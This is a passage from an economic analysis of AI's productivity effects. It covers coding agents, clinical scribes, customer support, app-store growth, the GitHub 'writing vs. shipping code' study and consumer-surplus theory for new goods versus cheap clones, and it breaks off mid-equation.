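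Even the estimates of value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge such gains, reported the smallest of any group. METR also examined the seven people who claimed the largest gains, of tenfold or more. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value.

METR (2026) used transcripts to estimate how long people would have needed for the tasks they gave to Claude Code, and compared that with the time they spent. The resulting speedup is another upper bound, because it covers only tasks that people chose to hand over. Someone who does a tenth of the week's work ten times faster still gains less than 10% overall.

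By November 2026, METR had stopped asking developers to work without AI and instead compared two generations of model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast on this task. The pilot did not measure how either model compares with no AI, but if Opus 4.6 already helped, Fable 5's total gain over no AI must be larger.

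Evidence from real projects also suggests that AI has made some engineers much more productive. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce by hand each change to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work by this measure. These engineers work at an AI company and are probably among the best in the world at using its tools, so other engineers may gain less.

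The measurements suggest that coding agents now save many developers a substantial amount of time, though probably less than the developers think. How they use that time is less clear. DX, which sells software for measuring engineers' productivity, reports savings of more than six hours a week, but the share of time spent on new features rather than maintenance has stayed flat for a year. These measurements also don't establish whether the extra code has become software that people use.

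### Clinical notes

After each appointment, a doctor has to write a note recording what the patient said, what the examination showed and what happens next. Many American doctors finish these notes at home in the evening. AI scribes are meant to write the first draft. With the patient's permission, an app on the doctor's phone records the conversation, transcribes it and uses a language model to arrange the relevant parts into a note. The doctor then corrects and signs it.

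Two randomised trials published in 2025 tested how much this helps. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al.) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two products or to their usual way of working. Over two months, doctors given Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes relative to the control group. Those given Microsoft's DAX Copilot spent 1.7% less, which could easily have been chance.

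The doctors used the scribes in only about three visits in ten, which lowers the average saving. If all of Nabla's savings came from those visits, it would have cut the time spent on their notes by about a third. But the doctors probably picked the visits that suited it best, so using it in every visit might save less time per note.

The other trial was more encouraging. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Improve Health Practitioner Well-Being* (Afshar et al.) introduced a scribe to 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin's health system in stages over 24 weeks. Clinicians spent about half an hour less per day on documentation, and their burnout scores fell significantly. Burnout scores also improved a little in Los Angeles. Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had the scribe, so some of the improvement could reflect relief at being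 given help.

Results from a much larger rollout are closer to those from Los Angeles. Tierney and colleagues (2025) counted 15,791 hours saved across more than 2.5 million visits at the Permanente Medical Group in California, or about 22 seconds a visit. Doctors may like scribes for reasons other than saving time, such as being able to look at the patient instead of typing.

Mistakes are the main risk. Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported occasional clinically significant errors, with omissions among the most common. An omission is easy to miss when the rest of the note reads well, so doctors have to check each draft, which reduces the time saved.

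Scribes may also affect what patients and insurers pay. American insurers generally pay more for a visit when the note documents more complicated problems. A scribe that records every complaint could therefore raise the bill without changing the care. Some of the increase would be fair payment for work that doctors used to leave out of their notes, and some would only move money from insurers to hospitals. A 2025 review by the Peterson Health Technology Institute found that scribes seemed to reduce burnout but their financial effects were still unclear.

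An AI scribe does an old task with less effort. Some doctors already had human scribes who typed notes during appointments, but most clinics couldn't afford one for every doctor. If making a service affordable counts as new value, the product is new to most of its users, and it makes a tiring job more bearable. But doctors still see the same patients in the same order, and so far there is little sign of the deeper reorganisation that would make the product transformative.

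### Customer support

Customer support offers some of the earliest good evidence on AI at work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 agents who answered customers' technical questions by text chat for a large software company. An AI tool read each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. The tool had learned from past chats, including which replies the company's best agents gave.

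The company introduced the tool to different groups of agents at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting. Suppose agents with the tool go from 2.0 solved problems an hour to 2.5, while those without it go from 2.0 to 2.2. The researchers would attribute 0.2 of the improvement to something else, perhaps an easier month, and the remaining 0.3 to the tool. This method can overstate the tool's effect if managers gave it first to teams that were about to improve anyway, but it is much more reliable than only comparing the same agents before and after they got the tool.

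The tool raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a research review from the International Center for Law & Economics, reports a 36% increase among the least skilled fifth of agents. Customers remained about as satisfied, and fewer new agents quit. The most skilled agents gained little speed, and the quality of their answers fell slightly. This makes sense if the tool mostly passed on to beginners what skilled agents already knew, which companies had long tried to do through training.

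The tool in that study was based on a model older than ChatGPT, and a person was always in charge. Companies have since tried to remove the person. The Swedish payments firm Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said customers resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from 11.

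Klarna's later experience suggests that those figures were an incomplete measure of service quality. A short chat can mean that the customer got an answer or gave up, and the figures could not fully distinguish the two. In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, and kept the AI assistant for routine questions.

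Both kinds of product do existing work more cheaply. Automated agents have the larger effect because they change who does the job and let small firms answer customers overnight. The best result for customers is usually the same answer as before, but sooner.

### Law and accounting

Legal work seems well suited to language models because so much of it is reading and writing. In a randomised trial, Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students complex assignments to do with or without AI. According to a summary by the International Center for Law & Economics, students with AI worked 50% to 130% faster and produced clearer, better-organised documents. At those speeds, a ten-hour assignment would take about four to seven hours.

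The trial compared two kinds of tool. The one that looked up legal sources before answering reduced citation errors, while the other, a general model that reasons at length before replying, improved the legal analysis. Invented citations have embarrassed many lawyers in court, so a product that combined the two would be more useful than either alone.

Unlike students in an experiment, practising lawyers have clients and a reputation to lose. They have to check everything that goes to court, which may use up much of the time AI saves. Many also charge by the hour, so clients only benefit if firms lower their bills or take on more work. The most likely new activity is advice for people who would otherwise have gone without a lawyer, but a trial in which trained students complete assignments doesn't measure how well AI would serve these people.

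Accounting offers better evidence of reorganisation. Choi and Xie combined a survey of 277 accountants with records from a technology firm. The same review reports that accountants who used AI supported 18% more clients a week, and companies closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner. About 9% of working hours moved from routine data entry to tasks such as talking to clients. These are correlations, so more efficient firms may have adopted AI first. If AI did cause these changes, it has slightly changed what accountants do as well as making them faster, much as the spreadsheet did.

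### Scientific research

AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, is the clearest case of AI opening up a new activity. A protein is a long chain of molecules that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape in the laboratory could take months or years, and scientists had found fewer than 200,000 in half a century. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the chain alone. By 2022, DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, nearly every one known to science, and anyone can look them up for free.

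AlphaFold gives researchers a good first guess at the shape of almost any protein, which no laboratory could buy before. That makes it more clearly new than any office product. Its predictions vary in quality, and biologists still need experiments to confirm the important details, but they can now predict first and experiment afterwards. AlphaFold predates ChatGPT and isn't a chat assistant, so it is weak evidence of what better language models have added.

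Language models' effect on research is easiest to see inside the companies that make them. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this doesn't mean that discoveries increased by the same factor. From Anthropic's figure, METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had at least doubled the effective output of the company's researchers under several standard economic models. The estimate, which others at METR disagree with, assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

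METR later spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic directly, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, though estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

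Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. If the central estimate is right, AI has made one kind of research much faster but has changed its nature less. AI researchers are also unusually well placed to benefit, because they work mostly in code and can quickly test ideas on a computer, whereas a biologist with a promising protein has to wait for cells to grow.

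## Has cheaper coding produced more software that people use?

If coding agents save as much time as developers believe, some of that time should go into making new software. The programmer Mike Judge proposed this as a test in *Where's the Shovelware?* (September 2025), where he asked why there was no flood of shovelware, meaning software made quickly with little care for quality.

Judge, an early adopter of AI coding, thought it made the work about 25% faster, but began to doubt this after METR's first trial, in which developers felt faster but were slower. Judge's own records were too noisy to show an effect, and getting a clear answer would have taken another four months, so Judge counted new software worldwide instead, which was quicker.

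Shovelware is useful to count because it needs almost nothing except code. Anyone can put a Tetris clone on Steam, the online games shop, without the approval from lawyers, auditors and a committee that a bank's new payment system needs. Judge expected to see 10,000 Tetris clones there. He found no such increase in the data, so he suspected that developers who reported enormous gains were fooling themselves.

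Searls (2025), in *I've got your shovelware right here*, replied that much of Judge's data ended in March or April 2025, just as the tools became good enough to matter. If so, Judge had mostly tested the tools that came before coding agents, and the argument had not yet been fairly tested.

### Python packages

Six months later, in *So where are all the AI apps?*, Gallagher and Dimmendaal (2026) of the AI company Answer.AI tried again with newer data. They looked at PyPI, the main public library of packages for the programming language Python. A package is a bundle of code that other programmers can reuse, for example to draw charts or read spreadsheets. The number of new packages showed no lasting jump after ChatGPT's release, and the few spikes came from floods of spam and malicious software.

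Anyone can upload an empty package, so the researchers also looked at the 1,500 most-downloaded packages. The median package had five releases a year before ChatGPT, six in 2022 and five again in 2025.

Popular packages created after ChatGPT did stand out, with a median of 35 releases a year in 2023. Young packages always change more often than old ones, but the gap was much wider than in earlier years. Most of it came from packages about AI, which reached about 55 releases a year.

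Gallagher and Dimmendaal offer two explanations for the jump. People who build AI tools may be better at using them, or investors may have paid for more programmers to work on AI. They doubt that skill explains most of the jump, and the timing supports their view, because the peak came in 2023, about two years before coding agents were widely used. Better coding tools therefore can't be the main cause.

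PyPI is a limited guide to software as a whole, because people who build apps don't need to publish packages. Coding agents may even reduce the supply of small packages by making it easier to write a function than to look for one. The PyPI figures are good evidence against the claim that all programmers have become ten times as productive, but much weaker evidence about apps.

### The App Store fills up

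The surge in new apps that Judge had looked for was already under way in Apple's App Store when Answer.AI published. Tilley (2026), in *The Vibe Coding Effect?*, reports Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new apps a year fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024. It then rose by 30% in 2025, to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, there were 235,800 new apps, 84% more than in the same quarter of 2025.

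The second quarter had even more new apps. Sellers (2026), in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%*, cites Sensor Tower's figure of about 560,000 new apps in the first half of the year, double the number a year earlier. Subtracting the first quarter leaves about 324,000 for the second, or 108,000 a month.

The number of new apps has mostly returned to an earlier level. According to Birchtree's *2026 is on pace for more than 1 million new app* (2026), the App Store gained about 1.1 million apps in 2016, roughly what it is on course to gain in 2026. Sensor Tower's percentages imply a lower figure for 2016, nearer 900,000. Either way, the store added apps at a similar rate ten years ago, when people wrote nearly all the code by hand. The number of new apps clearly depends on fashion and the hope of profit as well as the cost of coding.

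Tech Edition's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026) reports that Appfigures, another firm that tracks app stores, found an 80% rise in new iOS apps in the first quarter of 2026, close to Sensor Tower's 84%. The rise was 60% when Appfigures included Google Play, the main Android store. In April, growth across the two stores reached 104%, according to Digital Today (2026). Games were still the largest category, but utilities had risen to second place and productivity apps had entered the top five for the first time.

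The remaining differences probably come from the tracking firms' methods. These firms collect the store's public listings at intervals and work out which apps are new. They can differ in how often they check, whether they count an app that appears in only one country, and how they treat an app that disappears and comes back. A firm that counted only apps still in the store would miss many that Apple has since removed. It would undercount the older years most and so exaggerate the growth.

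Growth estimates can differ even when they use the same firm's data. The Decoder's *Vibe coding may be behind a 60 percent spike* describes a chart based on Sensor Tower's figures that put growth for 2025 at 24%, not 30%. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight, but the surge is well established.

### Apple's response

Apple can partly limit the number of new apps, because its staff review every app before it goes on sale. In its guidelines, Apple tells developers not to copy a popular app or make small changes to one and present it as their own. Since November 2025 it has also barred developers from using another developer's icon, brand or product name without permission. Apple can also reject apps that do too little to be useful, or that add to a crowded category without offering anything distinctive.

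These rules work best against impostors, such as an app that uses ChatGPT's name and logo. A new habit tracker with its own name, design and code is harder to reject, even if hundreds already exist. The reviewer has to decide whether it is different enough, and no rule requires evidence that anybody wants it.

Apple has presented the surge as good news. Digital Today reports that Apple's head of marketing, Greg Joswiak, said talk of the App Store dying in the age of AI "may have been greatly exaggerated". VibeCodeHQ's *Q1 App Store Submissions Jumped 84% as Vibe Coding Tools Took Over* cites Apple as saying it handles more than 200,000 submissions a week and finishes 90% of reviews within 48 hours. Sensor Tower's count for the same quarter works out at about 18,000 new apps a week, so more than nine in ten submissions must have been something else, mainly updates to existing apps and submissions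 that Apple rejected.

### More apps, but hardly more downloads

People have not downloaded many more apps. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that downloads rose by 2% in the first half of 2026, while the number of new apps doubled. According to 吳 (2026), in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態 ChatGPT躍全球營收冠軍、手遊面臨挑戰*, Sensor Tower counted 37.6 billion app downloads worldwide in the third quarter, up 0.1% on a year earlier.

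Spending in apps rose 4.4%, to $45 billion. Revenue from generative AI apps roughly doubled, and ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the world's highest-earning app. But there is no sign that consumers were spending much on the thousands of apps written with the help of AI.

Apple's finance chief also said the App Store's performance in the three months to September was "similar to the prior year", according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Apple says mobile gaming headwinds held App Store performance flat* (2026). Apple blamed weakness in mobile games and changes to its business model in certain countries. Courts have forced Apple to open its stores, so its App Store revenue may not include some purchases now made elsewhere.

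Total downloads are a crude test, however, because they combine new apps with old ones. A phone owner who replaces a bad budgeting app with a good one may also download no more apps over the year than before. A better test would track the new apps themselves and show where the extra code goes before it reaches a store.

### Following the code

The most thorough study of this question is *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026). They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where programmers most often store and share code. Work on GitHub leaves a record at each stage. A developer writes lines of code in files, then saves a bundle of related changes as a *commit*. The developer can then open a *pull request* to ask colleagues to check the changes and add them to the project. When a version is ready for users, the project's owners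 can publish it as a *release*.

The researchers compared autocomplete tools, such as the early GitHub Copilot, with two generations of coding agents. Interactive agents, from early 2025, work while the developer watches. Autonomous agents work on a task independently and then submit a pull request.

They identified users partly from traces in the code. For instance, Claude Code reads instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, so a developer who adds that file to a project almost certainly uses Claude Code. For Copilot, they had confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

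The researchers used a matched event study, which pairs each adopter with a similar person who didn't adopt. People often try a new tool at the start of a busy period, so simply comparing adopters before and after would be misleading. Someone who first used Codex on June 10, 2025 might be matched with someone who opened a pull request on June 10, 2024 and had made about as many commits in the previous 11 weeks. The matches come from a year earlier because many people who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

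For each pair, the researchers subtracted the match's percentage change from the adopter's, using the same logic as the customer support study. They then averaged these differences and took their main results from weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
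| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +31% |

The paper rounds the sums to 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Autonomous agents add nothing to the figure for releases because they can't publish a release themselves.

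No single group of developers showed the full 180%. The autocomplete effect comes from developers who adopted it in 2022, and the agent effects from those who adopted agents in 2025. Adding these effects assumes that someone with all three tools would get all three gains.

The figures are also averages of individual percentages, which give an occasional programmer the same weight as a prolific one. Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another who goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only about 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers gained 217% and the most active quarter gained 62%, so the total amount of code grew by a smaller percentage than the average gain.

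Several checks support this result. The researchers applied the same method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a long-run rise in commits of about 23%. Even if that whole rise came from people adopting tools when they were busy, most of the 109% rise for interactive agents would remain. Their estimate for autocomplete is close to the 26% from earlier randomised trials. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect rose sharply after Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025, as one would expect if the tool caused the increase.

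The estimate for releases is the least reliable because it covers only developers who already had a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, about one in six of the Claude Code users. It excludes anyone whose first release came after they started using AI. The study also leaves out vibe coding products such as Lovable and Replit, whose customers are mostly not programmers, so it would miss people like the choir treasurer.

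Results also varied widely by tool. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users but by about 1% or less among users of Codex and GitHub's interactive agent. Each tool may have attracted different kinds of programmers, so these figures aren't a fair comparison of the products.

Two of the three authors have ties to Microsoft, which sells Copilot and would benefit from a finding that coding tools greatly increase output. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the working paper, discloses that Demirer and Musolff used to hold research posts at Microsoft and are now its paid consultants. The paper also relied on Microsoft's data. However, the ties don't obviously explain the result, because the paper's main conclusion is less favorable to coding tools and its largest gains went to users of a rival's product.

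### Why the gains shrink

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model. Each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with new human work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to build. If AI speeds up only the first stage, code accumulates at the later stages because people there work no faster than before.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes. At higher values, more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The researchers estimate a value of 0.25 between code and human effort, so if human work became 10% more expensive relative to code, developers would raise their ratio of code to human work by only about 2.5%.

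If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A*, the model predicts that the output of the next will grow by

*G* = (*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution and *θ* measures how much each stage depends on the one before. The researchers chose the values that best fitted the results for autocomplete, which directly affects only the writing of code. These were about 0.75 for *θ* and 0.25 for *σ*, so *ρ* is −3.

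Autocomplete users wrote 228% more lines, so *A* is 3.28. The formula then gives a *G* of 1.54, or 54% more files, compared with a measured increase of 51%. When each *G* becomes the *A* for the next step, the formula predicts 30% more commits (36% measured), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%).

The model also limits how much cheap code can raise output, because when *σ* is below 1, *A*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *A* grows. With these values, an unlimited supply of free code would raise the output of the next stage by only 59%. After that gain passed through all five later stages, releases would rise by only about 9%, slightly more than they had already risen with autocomplete.

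Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice this ceiling. In the model, that is possible only if the agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI does more of the work in those stages. Firms can also move people to the stages where work piles up. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports Demirer's advice to use smaller teams and put more effort into finishing and maintaining products.

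The value of 0.25 is a rough estimate because it comes from fitting two parameters to five results for one tool. The model also assumes that every stage works in the same way and that human effort at each later stage stays fixed, but developers who save time writing code can spend it on review.

Part of the shrinkage may come from how output is measured rather than from a bottleneck. AI agents tend to write longer code than people do, so 741% more lines doesn't mean 741% more work. Longer code can't explain why the gain keeps shrinking between commits and releases, but release counts can miss improvements that benefit users. A team that publishes a new version every month will have 12 releases a year even if AI lets it put twice as many improvements into each one.

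### What happened to the new apps

The researchers then looked at four places where people get software. They used repeated snapshots of each store, so apps that had since disappeared still counted.

| Store | New software per month before | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000 to 50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | about 100,000 (April 2026) |
| Google Play | about 42,000 (January 2025) | about 60,000 (mid-2026) |
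| Chrome Web Store, for browser extensions | about 5,000 (2023) | about 13,000 (mid-2026) |
| SourceForge, for desktop programs | no clear change | no clear change |

The App Store figure is close to Sensor Tower's, though it comes from a different firm's data. The Google Play figure shows a partial recovery, because the store was gaining more than 120,000 apps a month in mid-2020.

Demirer and colleagues added up how much use each month's new apps and browser extensions attracted in their first three months. They counted downloads on Google Play and users of Chrome extensions. For iOS they counted ratings, because Apple doesn't publish downloads. If the extra apps had found users, these totals should have grown with the number of apps. The totals stayed roughly flat on iOS and Android between 2024 and 2025. They fell on Chrome, but that decline began before coding agents arrived.

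A larger share of new apps also attracted almost no users. The share of new iOS apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 users rose from 18% to 31%, and Android had a smaller rise in apps with 100 downloads or fewer.

The researchers conclude that this evidence "rules out the principal channels" by which the extra apps could have benefited consumers. Total use would have jumped if a few of the new apps had been big hits, or risen gradually if many had each won a small audience, but the researchers found neither increase. People might also have switched to apps that suited them better, which could leave total use unchanged. The researchers reject this possibility because more of the new apps failed to win even a small audience.

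The evidence that there were no hits is strong, because an app that millions of people took up within three months would show clearly in the totals, and none did. The evidence against better matches between apps and users is much weaker, because the number of successful apps can rise while their share falls. Suppose a store gains 40,000 apps a month and 21% of them reach 10 ratings, which makes 8,400 apps. If it later gains 80,000 a month and 14% reach 10 ratings, that makes 11,200. The average app is doing worse, but consumers have 2,800 more apps a month that somebody uses, and some of those may suit them better than what they had.

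Ratings are also a rough measure of use. Few people rate apps, and if one user in 100 does, an app with 800 users will have only 8 ratings and count as a failure. Ratings don't show how much an app is worth to its users either. An app that helps 300 people with a rare illness keep track of their medicines could be worth more to them than a popular game is to its players.

The data also end in May 2026, and the researchers can judge an app only after it has been on sale for three months, so the newest apps they could follow came out in about February. According to Sensor Tower, more than half of the apps added to the App Store in the first half of 2026 came out after March. Some good apps also take longer than three months to attract users.

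Even where use is clearly low, the cause is unclear. The new apps may be poor; TechSpot (2026) describes most of them as apparently low-quality. Or they may be no worse than older apps but harder to find, because twice as many apps now compete for the same search results and the same limited user time. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish between these explanations.

If few people use the new apps because the apps are poor, better models may fix the problem, but they will make it worse by adding more apps if the reason is that people can't find them.

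Some browser extensions may have fewer than 10 users because their makers never looked for any. Someone who builds a tool for a family or a club may publish it in a store only because that is the easiest way to get it onto everyone's devices.

### Software that never reaches a store

These figures leave out a great deal of software. Companies write programs for their own staff, such as a tool that checks invoices against delivery notes, and have no reason to sell them. Demirer and colleagues name business and internal software as the main gap in their data. Coding agents may help most with this kind of software, since employers are spending heavily on them and an internal tool has staff ready to use it.

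Programs that people make for themselves are missing too. By app store measures, the choir treasurer's app would be a failure, because only one choir uses it and it probably has no ratings. But a million apps like it would show that the coding agent was a valuable product, even if nobody used an app made by someone else. Nobody has a reliable count of such programs, although the Claude Code records show that people who don't work in software make them.

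The third gap, and probably the largest, is improvements to existing apps. Most people spend their time in apps that are years old. If AI helps a bank fix the faults in its app, millions of customers benefit, but the number of new apps doesn't change. The large number of updates Apple reviews shows how much work goes into existing apps, but not whether updates have become better or more frequent. The flat release rate for popular Python packages is weak evidence against a large speed-up, since the data stops at the end of 2025 and doesn't measure what each release contains.

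The store data therefore support a narrower claim than the researchers make. Cheaper coding has produced many more published apps, but in their first months those apps have attracted almost no additional use. It is still unclear whether cheaper coding has improved the software people already rely on or produced many useful small tools for offices.

### The comparison with books

A similar surge in new books began earlier, because a language model can write a passable book without a programmer's help. By September 2023, Amazon had limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. The economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel measured the surge in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (2026). Demirer and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality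 fell.

Readers still gained slightly. Suppose a shop's new titles triple from 100,000 a year to 300,000, while the average number of readers per title falls from 50 to 20. Total readership of new books then rises from 5 million to 6 million. But many of those extra readers would otherwise have enjoyed an older book, so a threefold rise in titles can produce only a modest gain in consumer surplus.

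Books seem to show the small-audience effect that Demirer and colleagues looked for but didn't find in app stores. One likely reason is that people use books and apps differently. A reader who finishes a detective novel may soon want another, and a competent new one will do. But someone with a good calorie counter doesn't need a second, so a new app has to be enough better to justify the trouble of switching.

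Demirer and colleagues cite work by Goldberg and Lam that shows another possible outcome, in a marketplace for stock photography, where designers buy ready-made pictures. After the marketplace admitted AI-made images, the supply of pictures grew greatly, but the new ones also crowded out existing sellers. Some of the newcomers' sales were therefore taken from rivals, which is called business stealing, so a count of new pictures or of their sales would overstate what buyers gained.

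## How does a new application differ in value from a cheaper copy?

How much buyers gain from a new product depends on what else they could have bought. Economists learned to measure that gain by studying goods such as cars and breakfast cereals, and their method explains why two AI products with the same sales can differ greatly in value.

### The price at which nobody buys

In 1940 the British economist John Hicks suggested valuing a new product as if it had always been on sale, but at a price so high that nobody bought it. Economists call this price the virtual price. The launch then works like a price cut from the virtual price to the actual one.

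A demand curve shows how many people would buy a product at each price, and therefore the most each buyer would pay. Consumer surplus is the area under the curve and above the price.

A new good adds less value when it has close substitutes, because they lower its virtual price, the price at which nobody would buy it. In the introduction to *The Economics of New Goods*, Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) give the example of two Ford Escorts that differ only in their shade of blue. If the light blue car cost $100 more than the dark blue one, hardly anyone would buy it. If Ford stopped making it, buyers would take the dark blue one and be no worse off.

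When the demand curve is a straight line, the gain has a simple formula:

consumer surplus = revenue / (2*e*)

Here *e* is the price elasticity, the percentage of sales a product loses when its price rises by 1% and its rivals' prices stay the same. Suppose two apps each earn $10 million a month. The first has many close rivals and an elasticity of 10, so its users gain $0.5 million a month. The second has few rivals and an elasticity of 0.5, so its users gain $10 million a month, a difference that can't be seen in the two companies' sales.

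### What a new cereal was worth

*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) applied the method to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, which General Mills launched in 1989. The company already sold plain and Honey-Nut Cheerios, so one might expect a third kind to add almost no value.

Hausman used weekly supermarket records from seven U.S. metropolitan areas to estimate how sales of each cereal responded to its own price and to its rivals' prices. He estimated that demand for the new variety of Cheerios would fall to zero at about $7.14 a pound, roughly twice its average price of $3.48. Buyers nationwide gained an estimated $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents a person. The estimate fell to $66.8 million after he accounted for General Mills charging slightly more for its other Cheerios.

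No shop charged anything near $7, so the top of the demand curve is a guess. A more cautious estimate put the virtual price about 65% above the actual price. The choice of model matters even more. A common model that treats all cereals as equally similar gave about three times the surplus, because it didn't account for how close the new cereal was to the other Cheerios. Someone who valued a new chat assistant without allowing for its nearest rivals would overstate its value in the same way.

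In a comment on the paper, Bresnahan doubted that a "me, too" product could be worth so much. A price change can be used to measure demand only if something other than demand caused it, such as a rise in the cost of oats. Hausman assumed that costs were the reason when prices moved together in several cities. But a national advertising campaign could raise both sales and prices everywhere. People would then seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the estimated surplus would be too large. Hausman had suggested that supermarkets may not adjust prices to demand from week to week, which would reduce the problem. Bresnahan thought they would usually know about a campaign in advance.

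The dispute is over the size of the gain, not its definition. AI products are even harder to value from sales records because their launches get worldwide publicity and many are free. This is one reason economists use surveys instead.

### A clone and a novel product

An invented example shows how much substitutes matter. Suppose that monthly demand for a certain kind of app, in millions of users, is

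*Q* = 2 − 0.05*P*

where *P* is the monthly price in dollars. Demand reaches zero at $40. Serving each user costs $4 a month. One company sells the only such app for $20, so it has 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 1 million users. Their surplus is a triangle, ½ × (40 − 20) × 1 = $10 million a month. The company earns (20 − 4) × 1 = $16 million after the cost of serving them.

A rival then uses a coding agent to build an equally good copy and sells it for $5. All the existing users switch, and the lower price attracts others, so the copy has 2 − 0.05 × 5 = 1.75 million users. Their surplus is ½ × (40 − 5) × 1.75 = $30.6 million. The rival earns (5 − 4) × 1.75 = $1.75 million, and the first company earns nothing.

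Now suppose nothing like the app had existed, and a company launched the first one at $5. It would have the same 1.75 million users and the same revenue as the clone, but all of the surplus would be new.

| $ million a month | Incumbent alone | Clone takes over | Change due to clone | Change due to novel product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 20 | 8.75 | −11.25 | +8.75 |
| Consumer surplus | 10 | 30.6 | +20.6 | +30.6 |
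| Producers' earnings | 16 | 1.75 | −14.25 | +1.75 |
| Total value | 26 | 32.4 | +6.4 | +32.4 |

The novel product adds about five times as much value as the clone. The difference comes from the virtual price. Nobody would pay more than $20 for the clone while the original costs $20, but some people would pay nearly $40 for the novel product. (With no rivals, its maker would earn most by charging $22. The example keeps the price at $5 so that the two products have the same revenue.)

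Most of what buyers gain from the clone is a transfer from the first company. The million existing users each save $15, but that $15 million used to go to the company. The new value to society comes from the 750,000 people who would not pay $20. They gain $5.6 million, and the clone's maker earns $0.75 million from serving them, which add up to the $6.4 million. A cheap copy therefore creates new value, but much less than its users save.

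These figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the clone. If that cost were more than $6.4 million a month, society would be worse off. The figures also leave out what the first company spent on inventing the app. If inventors expect a $5 copy within weeks, some may not develop their apps, and users would get neither the original nor the copy.

Spending on this kind of app falls by more than half, even though more people use it and society is better off. Official statistics will record a 75% rise in real output if the price index treats the clone as the same product at a lower price, but a fall if it treats the clone as a separate product and misses the price cut. Total GDP may not fall, because buyers can spend the money they save on other things. But *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) warns that GDP can move in the wrong direction when a free product replaces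 a paid one. When people switched from paid text messages to WhatsApp, for example, GDP reflected the lost telephone revenue but not what users gained.

### Copies that only take customers

Suppose the clone also charged $20, instead of cutting the price, and took half of the first company's users. Buyers would gain nothing, but the clone's maker would earn $8 million a month after the cost of serving its users. It would therefore be willing to spend up to that much each month on developing and advertising a product that society didn't need.

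Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, show when such business stealing draws too many firms into a market. The products must be identical, each firm must pay a set-up cost, and the price must stay above the cost of serving one more customer. In one of their models, each firm decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. With the demand curve above and a set-up cost of $1 million a month, the best number of firms, *N**, and the number that enter, *Nₑ*, satisfy

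(*N** + 1)³ = (*Nₑ* + 1)² = 64.8

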